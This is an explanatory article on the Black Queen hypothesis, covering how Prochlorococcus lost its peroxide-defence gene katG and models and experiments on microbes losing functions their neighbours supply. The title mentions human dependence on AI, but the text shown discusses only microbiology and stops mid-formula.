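# The Black Queen hypothesis and human dependence on AI: losing functions that a partner supplies

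## What is the Black Queen hypothesis?

The Black Queen hypothesis is a theory in evolutionary biology about how organisms come to depend on one another by losing genes. Some of what a microbe does for itself also benefits the cells around it. If enough of its neighbours perform the same function, a microbe can lose that function, save the nutrients and energy it used, and rely on what leaks from its neighbours. It then grows slightly faster than its ancestors, but it can no longer live alone. Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012) proposed the idea in *The Black Queen Hypothesis* to explain why two of the most common bacteria in the ocean lack a defence they appear to need. Biologists have since applied it to leaked nutrients, the slime that holds bacterial films together, and the breakdown of antibiotics.

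### A microbe without a basic defence

The hypothesis grew out of work on *Prochlorococcus*, a cyanobacterium (a bacterium that lives by photosynthesis) about a thousandth of a millimetre across. It is the most abundant photosynthetic organism on Earth. In the warm, nutrient-poor surface waters where it lives, sunlight acting on dissolved organic matter produces hydrogen peroxide, and rain brings more. Peroxide punctures cell membranes and disables photosynthesis. Cyanobacteria defend themselves mainly with catalase-peroxidase, a large, iron-containing enzyme encoded by the gene *katG*.

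None of the *Prochlorococcus* genomes available in 2012 contained *katG*, while most genomes of its close relative *Synechococcus* did. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestor had the gene and the *Prochlorococcus* line lost it. Bacteria often acquire *katG* from one another, and *Prochlorococcus* acquires many other genes this way, so the continued absence of *katG* suggests that it would bring no net benefit. This is odd because sterile seawater left in the sun accumulates enough peroxide within hours to kill a pure culture of *Prochlorococcus*.

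A cell can rely on its neighbours to remove peroxide because peroxide passes through cell membranes about as easily as water does. When a cell breaks down the peroxide inside itself, more enters from outside, so it cannot clear its own interior without also clearing the water around it.

Morris, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Dependence of the Cyanobacterium Prochlorococcus on Hydrogen Peroxide Scavenging Microbes*, tested this at sea and in the laboratory. They filtered the microbes out of surface water at 11 stations in the Pacific and Atlantic and left the water in sunlight for a day. Peroxide rose from about 100 nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre) to an average of 800, with wide variation between stations, but did not change in samples kept in the dark. The researchers then added 800 nanomolar of peroxide to pure cultures of the three types of *Prochlorococcus* that live near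 the surface. All three died, and one strain lost more than 99% of its cells within 48 hours. When the cultures also contained *Alteromonas*, a marine bacterium that feeds on organic matter, the same strains withstood at least ten times that dose.

A further experiment isolated the cause. Very dilute *Prochlorococcus* grew poorly in a medium with 200 nanomolar of peroxide, and grew well if *Alteromonas* was there too. It also grew well in medium that *Alteromonas* had occupied for a day before the researchers filtered it out. But when they put the peroxide back into this cleaned medium, the improvement vanished. So whatever else *Alteromonas* had done to the water was not enough. (Disabling the catalase gene in *Alteromonas* did not stop it from helping in liquid cultures, apparently because it has other ways to remove peroxide. What the neighbours need is the removal, by whatever enzyme.)

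*Prochlorococcus* probably depends on other microbes for more than removing peroxide, though. Lu, Plummer and colleagues (2026), in *Vesicle-associated exudates from Alteromonas enhance growth and survival of Prochlorococcus*, found that *Alteromonas* also helps at later stages of a culture's growth by releasing proteins and small membrane-bound packets.

In a 2011 study, a strain from a deep-water lineage survived 800 nanomolar peroxide, a concentration that killed the surface strains. This seemed paradoxical because the surface lineages encounter the most peroxide, yet they were the least able to withstand it. Morris and colleagues reasoned that the surface lineages had evolved among microbes that were already removing peroxide from the water, and so had nothing to gain by keeping strong defences.

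It is less clear which microbes remove the peroxide. *Pelagibacter*, the most abundant of the ocean bacteria that feed on organic matter, also lacks catalase. Together with *Prochlorococcus* it makes up half or more of the microbes in some surface waters, so a minority must protect the rest. Calfee, Bowden and Zinser (2025), in *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress*, showed that this minority includes competitors. They raised peroxide to 800 nanomolar in steps over a day to mimic the effect of sunlight. When *Prochlorococcus* was alone, more than 99.9% of its cells died. With *Synechococcus* present at natural densities, about 90% died, and with *Alteromonas* there was no loss. Two kinds of tiny algae, *Micromonas* and *Ostreococcus*, gave protection similar to that of *Synechococcus* in a slightly milder test.

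The photosynthetic rivals' share of peroxide removal in the open sea depends on how many bacteria there can also break it down. Calfee and colleagues estimated that 100,000 *Alteromonas*-like cells per millilitre would remove nearly all the peroxide, but that with only 10,000, the rivals would remove more than half. The second estimate probably overstates the rivals' share, since it assumes that every *Synechococcus* cell has catalase. *Genomic capacities for Reactive Oxygen Species metabolism across marine phytoplankton*, a 2023 survey, found strains of both *Synechococcus* and *Prochlorococcus* with no genes left for removing peroxide. A mathematical model by McCullough and Talmy (2026), in *Resource competition modeling suggests hydrogen peroxide determines competitive outcomes among oligotrophic cyanobacteria*, also suggests that the rivals could hardly remove enough peroxide alone. *Synechococcus*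 would have to exceed a million cells per millilitre to keep *Prochlorococcus* alive without bacterial help, and in nature it rarely passes 50,000.

A similar case occurs in fresh water, where the Nanopelagicales are a group of very common bacteria. Several teams tried for years to keep them in pure culture. According to *Streamlined and Abundant Bacterioplankton Thrive in Functional Cohorts*, these attempts succeeded only when researchers added working catalase to the medium.

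### Did selection remove the gene, or chance?

A loss-of-function mutation is a genetic change that stops a gene from working. Natural selection can spread it through a population if cells without the working gene reproduce faster. Genetic drift, the change in gene frequencies by chance, can spread it even if the loss is harmful, and drift is strongest in small populations.

Laboratory experiments have produced gene loss both by chance and by selection. Morris and colleagues contrast a study of *Salmonella*, in which researchers started each day's population from a single cell, with one of *Escherichia coli*, in which they transferred about five million cells each day. The *Salmonella* lost large amounts of DNA, often to their detriment. In the *E. coli* study, 12 separate populations lost the same block of genes, and the loss gave them an advantage of about 1%. Chance alone is unlikely to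 have removed the same block in all 12. Bacteria that live inside animals resemble the *Salmonella*, because few of them pass from one host to the next.

*Prochlorococcus* lives free in the water in enormous numbers, which Morris and colleagues took in 2012 as strong evidence for selection. Losing *katG* also had a plausible benefit. The 2011 study, which had not decided between selection and drift, estimated that a cell without the gene needs about 0.2% less iron, and iron is scarce in much of the ocean. The estimate is rough because it uses enzyme counts from *E. coli*.

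Zhang, Hellweger and Luo (2024), in *Genome reduction occurred in early Prochlorococcus*, object that today's population sizes are poor evidence about the distant past, when most of the genes disappeared. Mutations that replace one building block of a protein with a chemically dissimilar one do more harm than those that substitute a similar one, so selection normally removes more of them. The common ancestor of all but the earliest-branching *Prochlorococcus* lineage accumulated an excess of dissimilar replacements when its genome shrank most. In computer simulations, such an excess appeared only when the effective population size (roughly, the number of individuals that contribute to later generations) fell to 100,000 or less. The main surface group today has an effective population size of about 17 million. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ice ages called Snowball Earth, more than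 600 million years ago, confined *Prochlorococcus* to a few refuges, where drift outweighed selection.

Sun and Blanchard (2014), in *Strong Genome-Wide Selection Early in the Evolution of Prochlorococcus*, reconstructed the same early shrinkage from 18 genomes but linked it to strong selection. Caceres, Krasovec and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of cellular nutrient economy on the evolution of genome size*, calculated how much phosphorus and nitrogen a cell saves by losing DNA that encodes no protein. When *Prochlorococcus* is short of phosphorus, losing a single base pair, one "letter" of DNA, saves enough for selection to outweigh drift. But their calculation uses population sizes like those of living species, so it does not rule out an ancient population crash.

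The case for selection looks stronger for *katG* than for the genome as a whole. The earliest-branching lineage also lacks catalase, which suggests that the gene was lost before the episode that Zhang and colleagues describe. Even during a population crash, selection might have acted on the saving. Caceres and colleagues use the standard rule that selection prevails over drift when an advantage exceeds one divided by the effective population size. For a population of 100,000 that threshold is 0.001%, and a 0.2% saving, if it translated fully into faster growth, would be 200 times that. The loss of the surface lineages' remaining resistance to peroxide is harder to attribute to selection, because it happened during the main genome shrinkage, for which drift is a serious candidate.

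Either way, *Prochlorococcus* now needs its neighbours. The dispute matters because, according to the Black Queen hypothesis, the loss was also an advantage when it happened.

### The queen of spades

The name comes from the card game Hearts, in which players try to score as few points as possible. The queen of spades carries as many points as all the other cards together, so players try to avoid it. But the card is a necessary part of the game, so someone has to end up with it. The name also plays on the older Red Queen hypothesis, which describes evolution as a race in which enemies, such as parasites and hosts, must keep adapting just to hold their place.

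In biology, the unwanted card is a leaky function, one whose benefit an organism cannot keep entirely to itself. Organisms that still perform the function are called helpers. Those that have lost it, gain from the loss and rely on the helpers are called beneficiaries. Helpers may just be the organisms that were slowest to lose the gene, and need not have evolved to help others.

The losses stop short of extinguishing the function. While helpers are common, losing the gene costs little and saves something. As they become rare, the benefit that escapes from them no longer suffices, and a further loss does more harm than good. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection: the advantage of a type depends on how common it is. Morris and colleagues put the balance into equations, and they name four features that their examples share:

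- The function is expensive in energy or nutrients.
- Only part of the community performs it.
- It is leaky enough for other species to use the product.
- The whole community needs the product, and not just the organism that makes it.

Nitrogen fixation, the conversion of nitrogen gas into a form that cells can use, fits all four. It is among the most energy-intensive processes in biology, and a shortage of usable nitrogen limits growth in many environments. Yet fewer than 1% of the cyanobacteria in the ocean fix nitrogen. Some of the nitrogen they fix escapes to others.

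The same pattern occurs with iron, which barely dissolves in water that contains oxygen. Many microbes release siderophores, molecules that bind iron and keep it available. Microbes that make no siderophores can also use the bound iron. Some bacteria that had failed to grow in the laboratory grew once researchers added a neighbour that makes siderophores.

These functions leak for different reasons. Cells cannot keep peroxide from diffusing in, so a cell that breaks it down unavoidably helps its neighbors to some extent. Where a cell actively transports a product in or out, evolution can reduce the leak, and Morris and colleagues expect such helpers to persist only if they get something in return.

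They also speculate that beneficiaries should lose further functions faster than helpers do. A cell that has lost one function needs fewer nutrients in total, so the next saving of the same size is proportionally larger. A community could end up with many pared-down beneficiaries and a few helpers that carry a whole set of functions on which the rest depend. The authors describe these helpers as "shooting the moon", the term in Hearts for deliberately collecting every scoring card.

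Meeting the four conditions does not show that a species lost the function in this way. Hesse and O'Brien (2024), in *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities*, point out that most of the evidence comes from comparing the genomes of living species. These comparisons often cannot show whether a dependence began when one microbe lost an ability or when it gained a new one, such as feeding on another's waste. They are also cautious about the popular argument that most bacterial species fail to grow in pure culture because they are beneficiaries, since the culture conditions may just be wrong. Experiments that look for dependence usually find little of it, but they use species that grow alone, which excludes the most likely beneficiaries.

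### Bystanders, cooperators and cheaters

Hesse and O'Brien argue that biologists use the word "cooperation" too freely. On the definition they adopt, a trait is cooperative only if it benefits the recipient and selection favoured it at least partly because of that benefit. Dung beetles live on elephant dung, for example, but elephants did not evolve to produce dung for the beetles' sake. Similarly, *Alteromonas* breaks down peroxide because peroxide would damage its own cells. The benefit to *Prochlorococcus* is incidental, so *Alteromonas* is not cooperating with it under this definition.

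The distinction changes what biologists need to explain. If a microbe reduced its own fitness to help an unrelated species, they would have to find a return benefit that keeps the behaviour going. (Help to close relatives can persist without one, since relatives are likely to carry the same genes.) A bystander needs no such explanation, because it would do the same thing if it were alone. The same molecule can fit both descriptions. Siderophores may be cooperative among close relatives within a species and benefit every other species nearby by accident.

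"Cheater" is also a poor general label for the beneficiary. Biologists usually use the word for a mutant that stops contributing to its own group and gains at the group's expense. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, for example, gathers into clumps in which most cells form a stalk and only some become spores. Mutants that rarely join the stalk produce more than their share of spores, and as they spread, the whole population can produce fewer spores. *Microbial cross-feeding stabilized by segregation of a dependent mutant*, a 2025 study, distinguishes cheaters, which harm the producer, from beneficiaries, which do not.

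*Prochlorococcus*'s lack of *katG* looks harmless to one of its helpers but not to the other. Morris and colleagues argue that a beneficiary harms its helper only if the same scarce resource limits them both. *Alteromonas* and *Prochlorococcus* probably do not compete for such a resource. *Alteromonas* feeds on organic carbon, which *Prochlorococcus* produces, so it may even get more food when *Prochlorococcus* thrives. *Synechococcus* is worse off because it spends scarce nutrients on an enzyme that keeps a more numerous competitor alive. The first mutant to lose *katG* would have been even closer to a cheater, since it lived among its own ancestors and competed with them for the same iron.

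A bystander can also become a cooperator. Hesse and O'Brien describe how two microbes might each lose a function that the other performs, so that each is both helper and beneficiary. Selection could then favour a cell that releases more than it needs for itself, because a healthier partner supplies more in return. The exchange would then meet Hesse and O'Brien's definition of cooperation, even though each original loss benefited only the microbe that lost the function.

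## When does it pay to lose a function?

A cell that loses a function keeps the nutrients it used to spend on it, and goes without whatever part of the benefit its neighbours do not replace. Morris and colleagues express both effects as fractions of the growth rate, so that one can set them against each other. They call the saving B, for benefit, and the harm C, for cost. A loss-of-function mutation spreads when B is greater than C. (Hamilton's rule, the standard account of how help between relatives evolves, uses the same letters differently. There, B is what the recipient gains and C is what the helper pays. Here both belong to the mutant.)

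### What the mutant saves

Before it can divide, a cell has to gather a certain amount of each nutrient, known as its quota. Let Qₐ be the ancestor's quota of whichever nutrient is scarcest, and Qₘ the mutant's. The saving is

B = (Qₐ − Qₘ) / Qₐ

For *katG* and iron, B is the 0.2% mentioned earlier, or 0.002. Morris and colleagues (2011) took the average number of copies of a protein in *E. coli*, about 1,270, and scaled it down to 75 because a *Prochlorococcus* cell has about a seventeenth of the volume. B is proportional to this number, so a cell that made 750 copies of the enzyme would save about 2%. Losing the gene and its enzyme would also save an estimated 0.14% of the cell's phosphorus and 0.05% of its nitrogen, so the loss is worth most where iron is scarce. Catalase in skin cells produces a damaging form of oxygen under ultraviolet light, and if the bacterial enzyme does the same,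 a cell near the surface might also benefit from losing it.

Morris and colleagues assume that saving a nutrient raises the growth rate in proportion, so a cell that needs 0.2% less iron grows 0.2% faster. This can only be true where iron limits growth, since a cell that is short of light gains nothing by saving iron. The same mutation can therefore be worth more in one place than in another. *Plasticity and epistasis strongly affect bacterial fitness after losing multiple metabolic genes* (2015) reports that the effect of deleting amino-acid genes from *E. coli* depended strongly on which of two carbon sources the cells were growing on.

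Under this assumption, even a tiny advantage can transform an enormous population fairly quickly. Suppose the ancestor doubles once a day. Its growth rate is then 0.693 per day (the natural logarithm of 2), and the mutants gain on it at 0.002 × 0.693 = 0.001386 per day. Morris and colleagues put the world's *Prochlorococcus* at 10²⁵ cells, which assumes 10,000 per millilitre in the top ten metres of a quarter of the Earth's surface. A single mutant starts out against 10²⁵ ancestors. When mutants make up 99% of the population, there are 99 of them to each ancestor, so the ratio has to grow by a factor of 99 × 10²⁵. The time this takes is

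ln(99 × 10²⁵) / 0.001386 ≈ 44,800 days, or about 123 years.

The mutants make up less than 1% of the population for roughly the first 105 of those years, then go from 1% to 99% in the last 18. Population size makes little difference because the takeover time depends on its logarithm, so ten times as many cells would add less than five years. The size of the saving matters much more. If nitrogen were the scarce nutrient and B were 0.05%, the takeover would last about 490 years.

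The calculation treats the ocean as one well-stirred tank. It also assumes that the first mutant's descendants survive, although most new mutants die out by chance even with a small advantage. In a population this large, the same mutation would keep arising, so a failed start would only delay the takeover. More importantly, the calculation assumes that C is zero throughout, which means that other microbes keep removing the peroxide however common the mutants become.

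### What the neighbours supply

Let k measure how much of the function a cell benefits from in total, whether the cell performs it or its neighbours do. For peroxide, k is the rate of removal. The formula is

k = k₀ + Σ NᵢLᵢkᵢ

Here k₀ is the cell's own activity, which is zero if the mutation has removed the function entirely. Σ adds up the contributions of every kind of neighbour. Each kind contributes its density (N) times its leakiness (L) times the activity of each of its cells (k). Leakiness is the share of the activity that benefits others, so a microbe that keeps the whole benefit inside has an L of zero.

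Laboratory measurements supply part of this sum for the sea. McCullough and Talmy use the rate at which one cell clears peroxide from the surrounding water, which corresponds to L times k. At their rates, 100,000 *Alteromonas* per millilitre clear 1.3 times the volume of the water each day. A *Synechococcus* cell clears peroxide about a seventh as fast, and 50,000 per millilitre, about the most the sea ever holds, clear only 0.09 of the volume each day. A few efficient helpers can therefore supply most of k.

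The calculation also assumes that every cell has equal access to what leaks. That is reasonable for a patch of surface ocean, but in a dense colony a mutant's closest neighbours are often its relatives, which also lack the function. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* found that *E. coli* mutants in such clusters drained the small pool of amino acids around them and grew even more slowly. Morris and colleagues accept that crowding changes which lineages lose functions and how much supply remains, but they expect the losses to happen anyway.

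The cost depends on how far the supply falls short. Let kₘ be the supply at which the cell grows at its maximum rate, μₘ, and let μ₀ be its growth rate with no supply at all. (With Q, the small m stood for the mutant. Here it stands for the maximum.) If growth rises in a straight line between these two points, the fraction of growth that the mutant forgoes is

C = (μₘ − μ) / μₘ = (kₘ − k)(μₘ − μ₀) / (kₘμₘ)

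A mutant that cannot live alone has a μ₀ of zero, and the formula shrinks to

C = (kₘ − k) / kₘ

In that case, the mutant's growth falls by the same percentage as its supply falls short. A mutant that receives 90% of what it needs loses 10% of its growth. If it could still grow at half speed with no supply, the same shortfall would reduce its growth by only 5%. Once the supply reaches kₘ, the mutant loses no growth, and any further supply makes no difference.

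### Where the losses stop

Losses stop paying when C has risen to equal B. For a mutant that cannot live alone, this happens when

k = (1 − B)kₘ

With a B of 0.002, losses stop once the supply is 0.2% below full need. With a B of 0.2, they continue until it is 20% below. Functions that use more of the scarce nutrient therefore end up in shorter supply. A 20% shortfall hurts every cell that depends on the supply, but a mutant that needs 20% less of the nutrient can build five cells from what used to make four. The shortfall reduces that to four, so the mutant does no worse than its ancestor did.

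Selection on individuals therefore maintains no reserve. Suppose a community removes peroxide twice as fast as its members need. A cell that stops contributing loses nothing, because C is zero whenever supply exceeds kₘ, so any saving favours the loss. Mutants then spread until the surplus is gone and supply falls slightly short. The spare capacity might have saved everyone in a bad year, but neither B nor C includes the effect of bad years. A cell that keeps the function as insurance uses resources on it in every generation, while its neighbours share the protection. Unless the supply fails often enough to favour such cells, the others outgrow them.

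Some communities may lose too many functions. *Reconciling concepts of black queen and tragedy of the commons* describes a simulation of soil microbes with two shared products. Where the community relied on exchange between species, loss-of-function mutants accumulated and threatened to deplete the shared products it depended on. Around simulated plant roots, where resources came from outside, the same kind of mutants increased total growth. The most successful species kept making the product that limited the community's growth, at a fairly small burden to themselves.

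Surplus capacity can persist for other reasons. The deep-water *Prochlorococcus* strain that withstood 800 nanomolar of peroxide has more resistance than it seems to need in its habitat, and Morris and colleagues suggested that the genes responsible may have other functions that preserve them. If so, the extra resistance would help in an emergency, but only by luck.

It is unclear whether peroxide in the open ocean is as close to harmful levels as the stopping rule implies. Surface water usually holds between 75 and 150 nanomolar. In the 2011 experiments, *Prochlorococcus* at natural densities held steady for two days at up to 200 nanomolar and lost many cells only at 400 or more. If sunlight produces peroxide at a constant rate, halving the rate of removal doubles the concentration, so from 100 nanomolar the supply of help could fall by about half with no visible harm.

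Two days of survival is a lenient test, though, because a cell can lose to a competitor long before it dies. In McCullough and Talmy's model, *Prochlorococcus* is normally better than *Synechococcus* at living on scarce ammonium, but it loses this advantage at about 80 nanomolar of peroxide. This is not the point at which B equals C, because McCullough and Talmy compare *Prochlorococcus* with a rival species rather than with the ancestor that still had *katG*, and they assume that harm rises steadily with concentration. It does suggest less slack than the survival tests alone indicate.

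### Does the ancestor survive?

So far we have treated the supply as fixed, but the spread of the mutants may change it. What happens to the ancestor depends on whether it does.

If the ancestor is the only helper, each mutant that takes an ancestor's place reduces the supply. The mutants spread more and more slowly, and stop when k has fallen to (1 − B)kₘ. If ancestors become any rarer, they grow faster than the mutants and recover. The two can therefore coexist indefinitely in well-mixed water, even though they compete for the same nutrient.

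The proportion of cells that remain ancestors depends mostly on how much the ancestors leak. If a population made up entirely of ancestors would supply ten times what a mutant needs, mutants with a saving of 0.2% spread until just under 10% of the cells are ancestors. With a saving of 20%, they spread until 8% of the cells are ancestors. If the all-ancestor population supplied exactly what a mutant needs, and the saving were 0.2%, 99.8% of the cells would remain ancestors. If it supplied only half of what a mutant needs, no mutant could begin to spread with either saving.

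If, however, an unrelated species supplies enough and does not compete with the mutant, the mutant can spread without reducing the supply. C then stays below B, and the ancestor dies out. This seems to have happened with *katG* in *Prochlorococcus*. *Less Is More*, a review of genome reduction in microbial communities, describes it as very likely that natural communities contain unrelated organisms able to support the mutant.

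Morris and colleagues expect species throughout the community to lose the function until B no longer exceeds C for any species that still has it. Hesse and O'Brien describe the species that keep the function as "stuck" with it.

A helper that competes with the beneficiary is an intermediate case. *Synechococcus* removes peroxide but also needs the ammonium that *Prochlorococcus* takes. In McCullough and Talmy's model, around 100,000 other peroxide-removing bacteria per millilitre allow *Synechococcus* and *Prochlorococcus* to coexist at realistic densities. If there are too few of these bacteria for the amount of peroxide entering the water, *Synechococcus* outcompetes *Prochlorococcus* despite removing peroxide itself.

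More detailed models support much of this picture. Zomorrodi and Segrè (2017), in *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies*, calculated growth rates from the whole network of chemical reactions in a cell. They first modeled yeast that makes an enzyme to split sucrose into simpler sugars, some of which drift to other cells. When producers and non-producers coexisted, their proportions settled at the same values regardless of which started rare. Glucose from outside reduced the producers' share and eventually eliminated them, just as an unrelated supplier eliminates the ancestor in the 2012 model.

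But the calculations also produced an outcome that is impossible under the 2012 equations. In simulated *E. coli*, each amino acid had a threshold of leakage above which the non-producers took over completely, and the population then collapsed because no cell was making the amino acid. The difference is probably due to how leakage affects the helper. In the 2012 equations, the helper benefits from all of its own activity, k₀, however much its neighbours also gain. That assumption fits peroxide removal, because a cell has no less clean water when its neighbours benefit from it too. But a cell that leaks an amino acid loses it and has to make another. A helper that loses enough in this way may grow more slowly than the non-producers, however rare it becomes.

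This limits the claim that losses stop before the function disappears. The claim is most secure for functions that a helper can share without having less itself. For other functions, it holds only while the leak is small. Zomorrodi and Segrè expect natural *E. coli* to stay below the thresholds, and published measurements show that the bacteria leak less of the amino acids that take more resources to make. Nobody has yet measured whether the leaks are below the thresholds.

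### One loss after another

The formula for B implies that beneficiaries should lose further functions faster than helpers do. A cell that needs 100 units of iron saves 10% by dropping a function that uses 10 units. It then needs only 90, so dropping another function that uses 10 saves 11.1%, and dropping a third saves 12.5%. A helper that still needs 100 units would save only 10% by dropping any one of these functions. Morris and colleagues conclude that it should become harder and harder for helpers to give rise to successful new beneficiaries, because the new mutants would face competitors that had already lost many more functions.

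The effect is very small for functions that use few resources. If every loss saves 0.2% of the original quota, then after a hundred losses the next one saves only 0.25% of what remains. The argument also holds only if everything else stays equal. *Plasticity and epistasis strongly affect bacterial fitness after losing multiple metabolic genes* compared *E. coli* that lacked the genes for making one, two or three amino acids, and found that the gains shrank as the losses added up.

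Losses do accumulate. *Strengthen or Weaken*, a review of how microbes come to feed one another, describes *E. coli* that evolved in a medium containing amino acids. After 2,000 generations, the average strain needed an outside supply of ten of them. The 2015 paper also examined computer reconstructions of the metabolism of 1,432 bacteria, and found that most pairs of amino-acid pathways were missing together more often than chance would predict. One loss may have made the next more advantageous, but a habitat rich in amino acids would produce the same pattern. There is good evidence that one loss often follows another, but only weak evidence that each loss speeds up the next.

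### Shooting the moon

A microbe would drift into the role of all-round helper by failing to lose genes when others did, rather than choosing it as a card player chooses to shoot the moon. Such a lineage would need more nutrients than its neighbours, so it would probably be rare. It would also be indispensable, making it what ecologists call a keystone species, one whose importance far exceeds its numbers. Removing peroxide could well be the job of such a species, because catalase works so fast that a few cells might protect the entire surface layer.

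Morris and colleagues suggest that such a helper enjoys "job security", since the community depends on its welfare. But this security applies more clearly to the function than to the species that performs it. When supply runs short, any cell that can still perform the function has an advantage over cells that cannot, which helps preserve the function. The beneficiaries' needs do not protect a particular helper from a virus or a better competitor.

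The helper's large genome may have another advantage. Fullmer, Soucy and Gogarten (2015) point out in *The pan-genome as a shared genomic resource* that when only a few cells survive a disaster or reach a new habitat, a cell that has kept every leaky function can start again alone, which a beneficiary probably cannot do.

Fullmer and colleagues also propose a "strong" version of the Black Queen hypothesis, in which no all-round helper exists. Every cell drops some functions and keeps others, so each is both helper and beneficiary. They support this with an estimate that there are about 58,000 different genes across all *Prochlorococcus*, although a single cell has only about 2,000. This shows that no cell carries every gene, but it is weak evidence for mutual dependence, because many of the scattered genes may have little effect on the cells that carry them. Fullmer and colleagues call for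 more surveys of genomes within populations to find out whether all-round helpers are missing.

In simulations, dependence can be one-sided or mutual. Zomorrodi and Segrè modelled *E. coli* that leak two amino acids, for 189 different pairs. For 139 pairs, there was a range of leakage in which a cell that made both could support one that made neither, and two cells that each made one could support each other. In both arrangements, neither partner could do better by changing alone. For several pairs, a cell that made both could not survive in a range of heavier leakage, so only exchange between two specialists was possible. A community of specialists has no single member on which all the others depend, but it can colonise a new place only if several types arrive together.

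## Do microbes lose functions this way in experiments?

Microbes sometimes lose functions this way in experiments. Bacteria that receive plenty of a nutrient from outside often lose the ability to make it, and the loss makes them grow faster. When bacteria have only what their neighbours leak, the same loss usually slows their growth, because most cells leak too little. Losing a function helps more often when the function works outside the cell, as some defences against antibiotics do. Bacteria can also turn a function down while they have a supply, which saves most of the resources it uses, so they gain less by losing it.

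### Bacteria that receive amino acids

An auxotroph is a microbe that cannot make a nutrient it needs and must take it from outside. In *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, D’Souza and Kost (2016) started with *E. coli* that could make all 20 amino acids found in proteins and looked for auxotrophs among its descendants. They grew eight populations in a medium with all 20 amino acids and eight in a medium with none. Every day they moved about 1,000 cells from each population into fresh medium, where they multiplied to about a million. The populations went through roughly ten generations a day, so 2,000 generations took about 200 days.

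At intervals, the researchers took 1,000 colonies from each population and copied them onto plates without amino acids, where auxotrophs cannot grow. In the populations that received amino acids, they found no auxotrophs during the first 500 generations. After 2,000 generations, six of the eight populations contained some, and a few of these auxotrophs needed all 20 amino acids.

Selection probably drove these losses. When D'Souza and Kost mixed auxotrophs with their ancestor in equal numbers, the auxotrophs grew faster than the ancestor if the medium contained amino acids and slower if it did not. The researchers also copied 13 mutations from the auxotrophs into the ancestor, one at a time. Seven of the mutations produced an auxotroph, and four of those seven gave a clear advantage when amino acids were available.

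But the auxotrophs never took over. They made up at most a fifth of any population, and at the end they made up between 0.6% and 7.5% of the six populations that had them. In one population they reached 5.7% after 1,500 generations and had fallen below detection 500 generations later. Cells that still made every amino acid had also evolved to outgrow the ancestor, with or without supplied amino acids, so comparing the auxotrophs with the ancestor overstates how well they did against the cells they competed with.

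Auxotrophs and self-sufficient cells also each did best when rare, and either type increased when it started as about 1% of a mixture. D'Souza and Kost suggest that the auxotrophs quickly use up the amino acids in the medium and then live on what the other cells release.

A small leak of amino acids seems able to support a small minority of auxotrophs. Auxotrophs appeared in three of the eight populations without added amino acids, where they made up only 1 to 2% of the cells and usually needed just one or two amino acids. They lost to the ancestor in an equal mixture, but they increased when they started at 1% among cells from their own population.

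### Which partner loses the function?

Hesse and O'Brien describe an experiment in which Adkins-Jablonsky and colleagues tested which of two partners would give up a function that both could perform. They engineered one type of *E. coli* to live on the sugar mannose and another to live on galactose, so the two would not compete for food. Both types carried a gene for beta-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks down the antibiotic ampicillin outside the cell. The researchers then let 18 mixed populations evolve.

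In 15 of the 18, the galactose type became sensitive to ampicillin and relied on the mannose type to remove it. If each type had been equally likely to end up in that position, a result this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. Each type's tolerance of ampicillin without the enzyme decided its role. The mannose type tolerated less, so losing the enzyme would have harmed it more. In terms of the 2012 equations, the galactose type had a higher μ₀ (the growth rate with no supply) and therefore a lower C for any given shortfall.

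Hesse and O'Brien consider it unclear whether this kind of difference would determine which species loses the function in nature. A species with a larger population or a higher mutation rate might lose it first simply because the right mutation appears sooner.

A partner can also make a function unnecessary without supplying it. *Synergistic epistasis enhances the co-operativity of mutualistic interspecies interactions* describes nine communities in which *Desulfovibrio vulgaris*, a bacterium that can live by respiring sulfate, evolved for 1,000 generations alongside a methane-producing microbe. Their nutrient exchange did not require sulfate respiration, and some *Desulfovibrio* lineages lost it, leaving them one fewer way to live without the partner. In many of the communities, though, a rare lineage kept the ability.

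### When neighbours leak too little

Evolution experiments like these show whether losses happen, but they do not measure what a newly dependent cell gains and loses. Ramesh and colleagues measured both in *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*. They deleted a gene from *E. coli* to create auxotrophs for methionine, proline or tryptophan, and placed them among normal *E. coli* in chambers 0.04 millimetres wide, where about one cell in ten was an auxotroph. They then filmed the chambers to track the growth of individual cells.

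Without added amino acids, the normal cells grew at 0.70 per hour, doubling about once an hour, while the auxotrophs grew at 0.23 per hour and took three hours to double. When the researchers supplied the missing amino acid, the auxotrophs grew at 0.90 per hour and the normal cells at 0.84. Losing the gene therefore raised the growth rate by about 7% (B), while relying on neighbours lowered it by about two-thirds (C). A mathematical model fitted to these measurements suggests that normal cells would have to leak about 25 times as much for the auxotrophs to outcompete them.

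Normal cells also grew slightly more slowly when many auxotrophs surrounded them. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that a cell usually takes back some of the amino acids it leaks, and that auxotrophs absorb them first. If so, supplying auxotrophs slows a cell's growth even if the cell does nothing to help them.

The experiment probably understates the supply in many natural habitats, because its cells were growing steadily on plentiful sugar and none were bursting. In the sea, viruses kill an estimated 20 to 40% of bacteria every day, spilling the cells' contents into the water. Stressed cells may also release more.

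The amount a microbe leaks can evolve. *Strengthen or Weaken* describes an experiment in which *Salmonella* lived on the waste of an *E. coli* strain that could not make methionine. The *Salmonella* evolved to release about 15 times as much methionine as before. A 25-fold increase is therefore not absurd, but the *Salmonella* got food in return, and a bystander would not.

Nitrogen fixation looked like a better candidate for loss than amino acid synthesis because it takes so much energy, and Morris and colleagues had used it as one of their main examples. Schakel and colleagues tested it with two species in *Microbial cross-feeding stabilized by segregation of a dependent mutant*. The helper was *Rhodopseudomonas palustris*, a photosynthetic, nitrogen-fixing bacterium engineered to release ammonium. The other species was *Vibrio natriegens*, and they included both the ancestor, which fixes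 its own nitrogen, and a mutant that cannot.

In a shaken culture, the mutant grew first, apparently on traces of nitrogen left in the medium. Within 24 hours the ancestor had overtaken it. A standard formula for growth on a scarce nutrient explains why:

growth rate = μₘ × S / (S + K)

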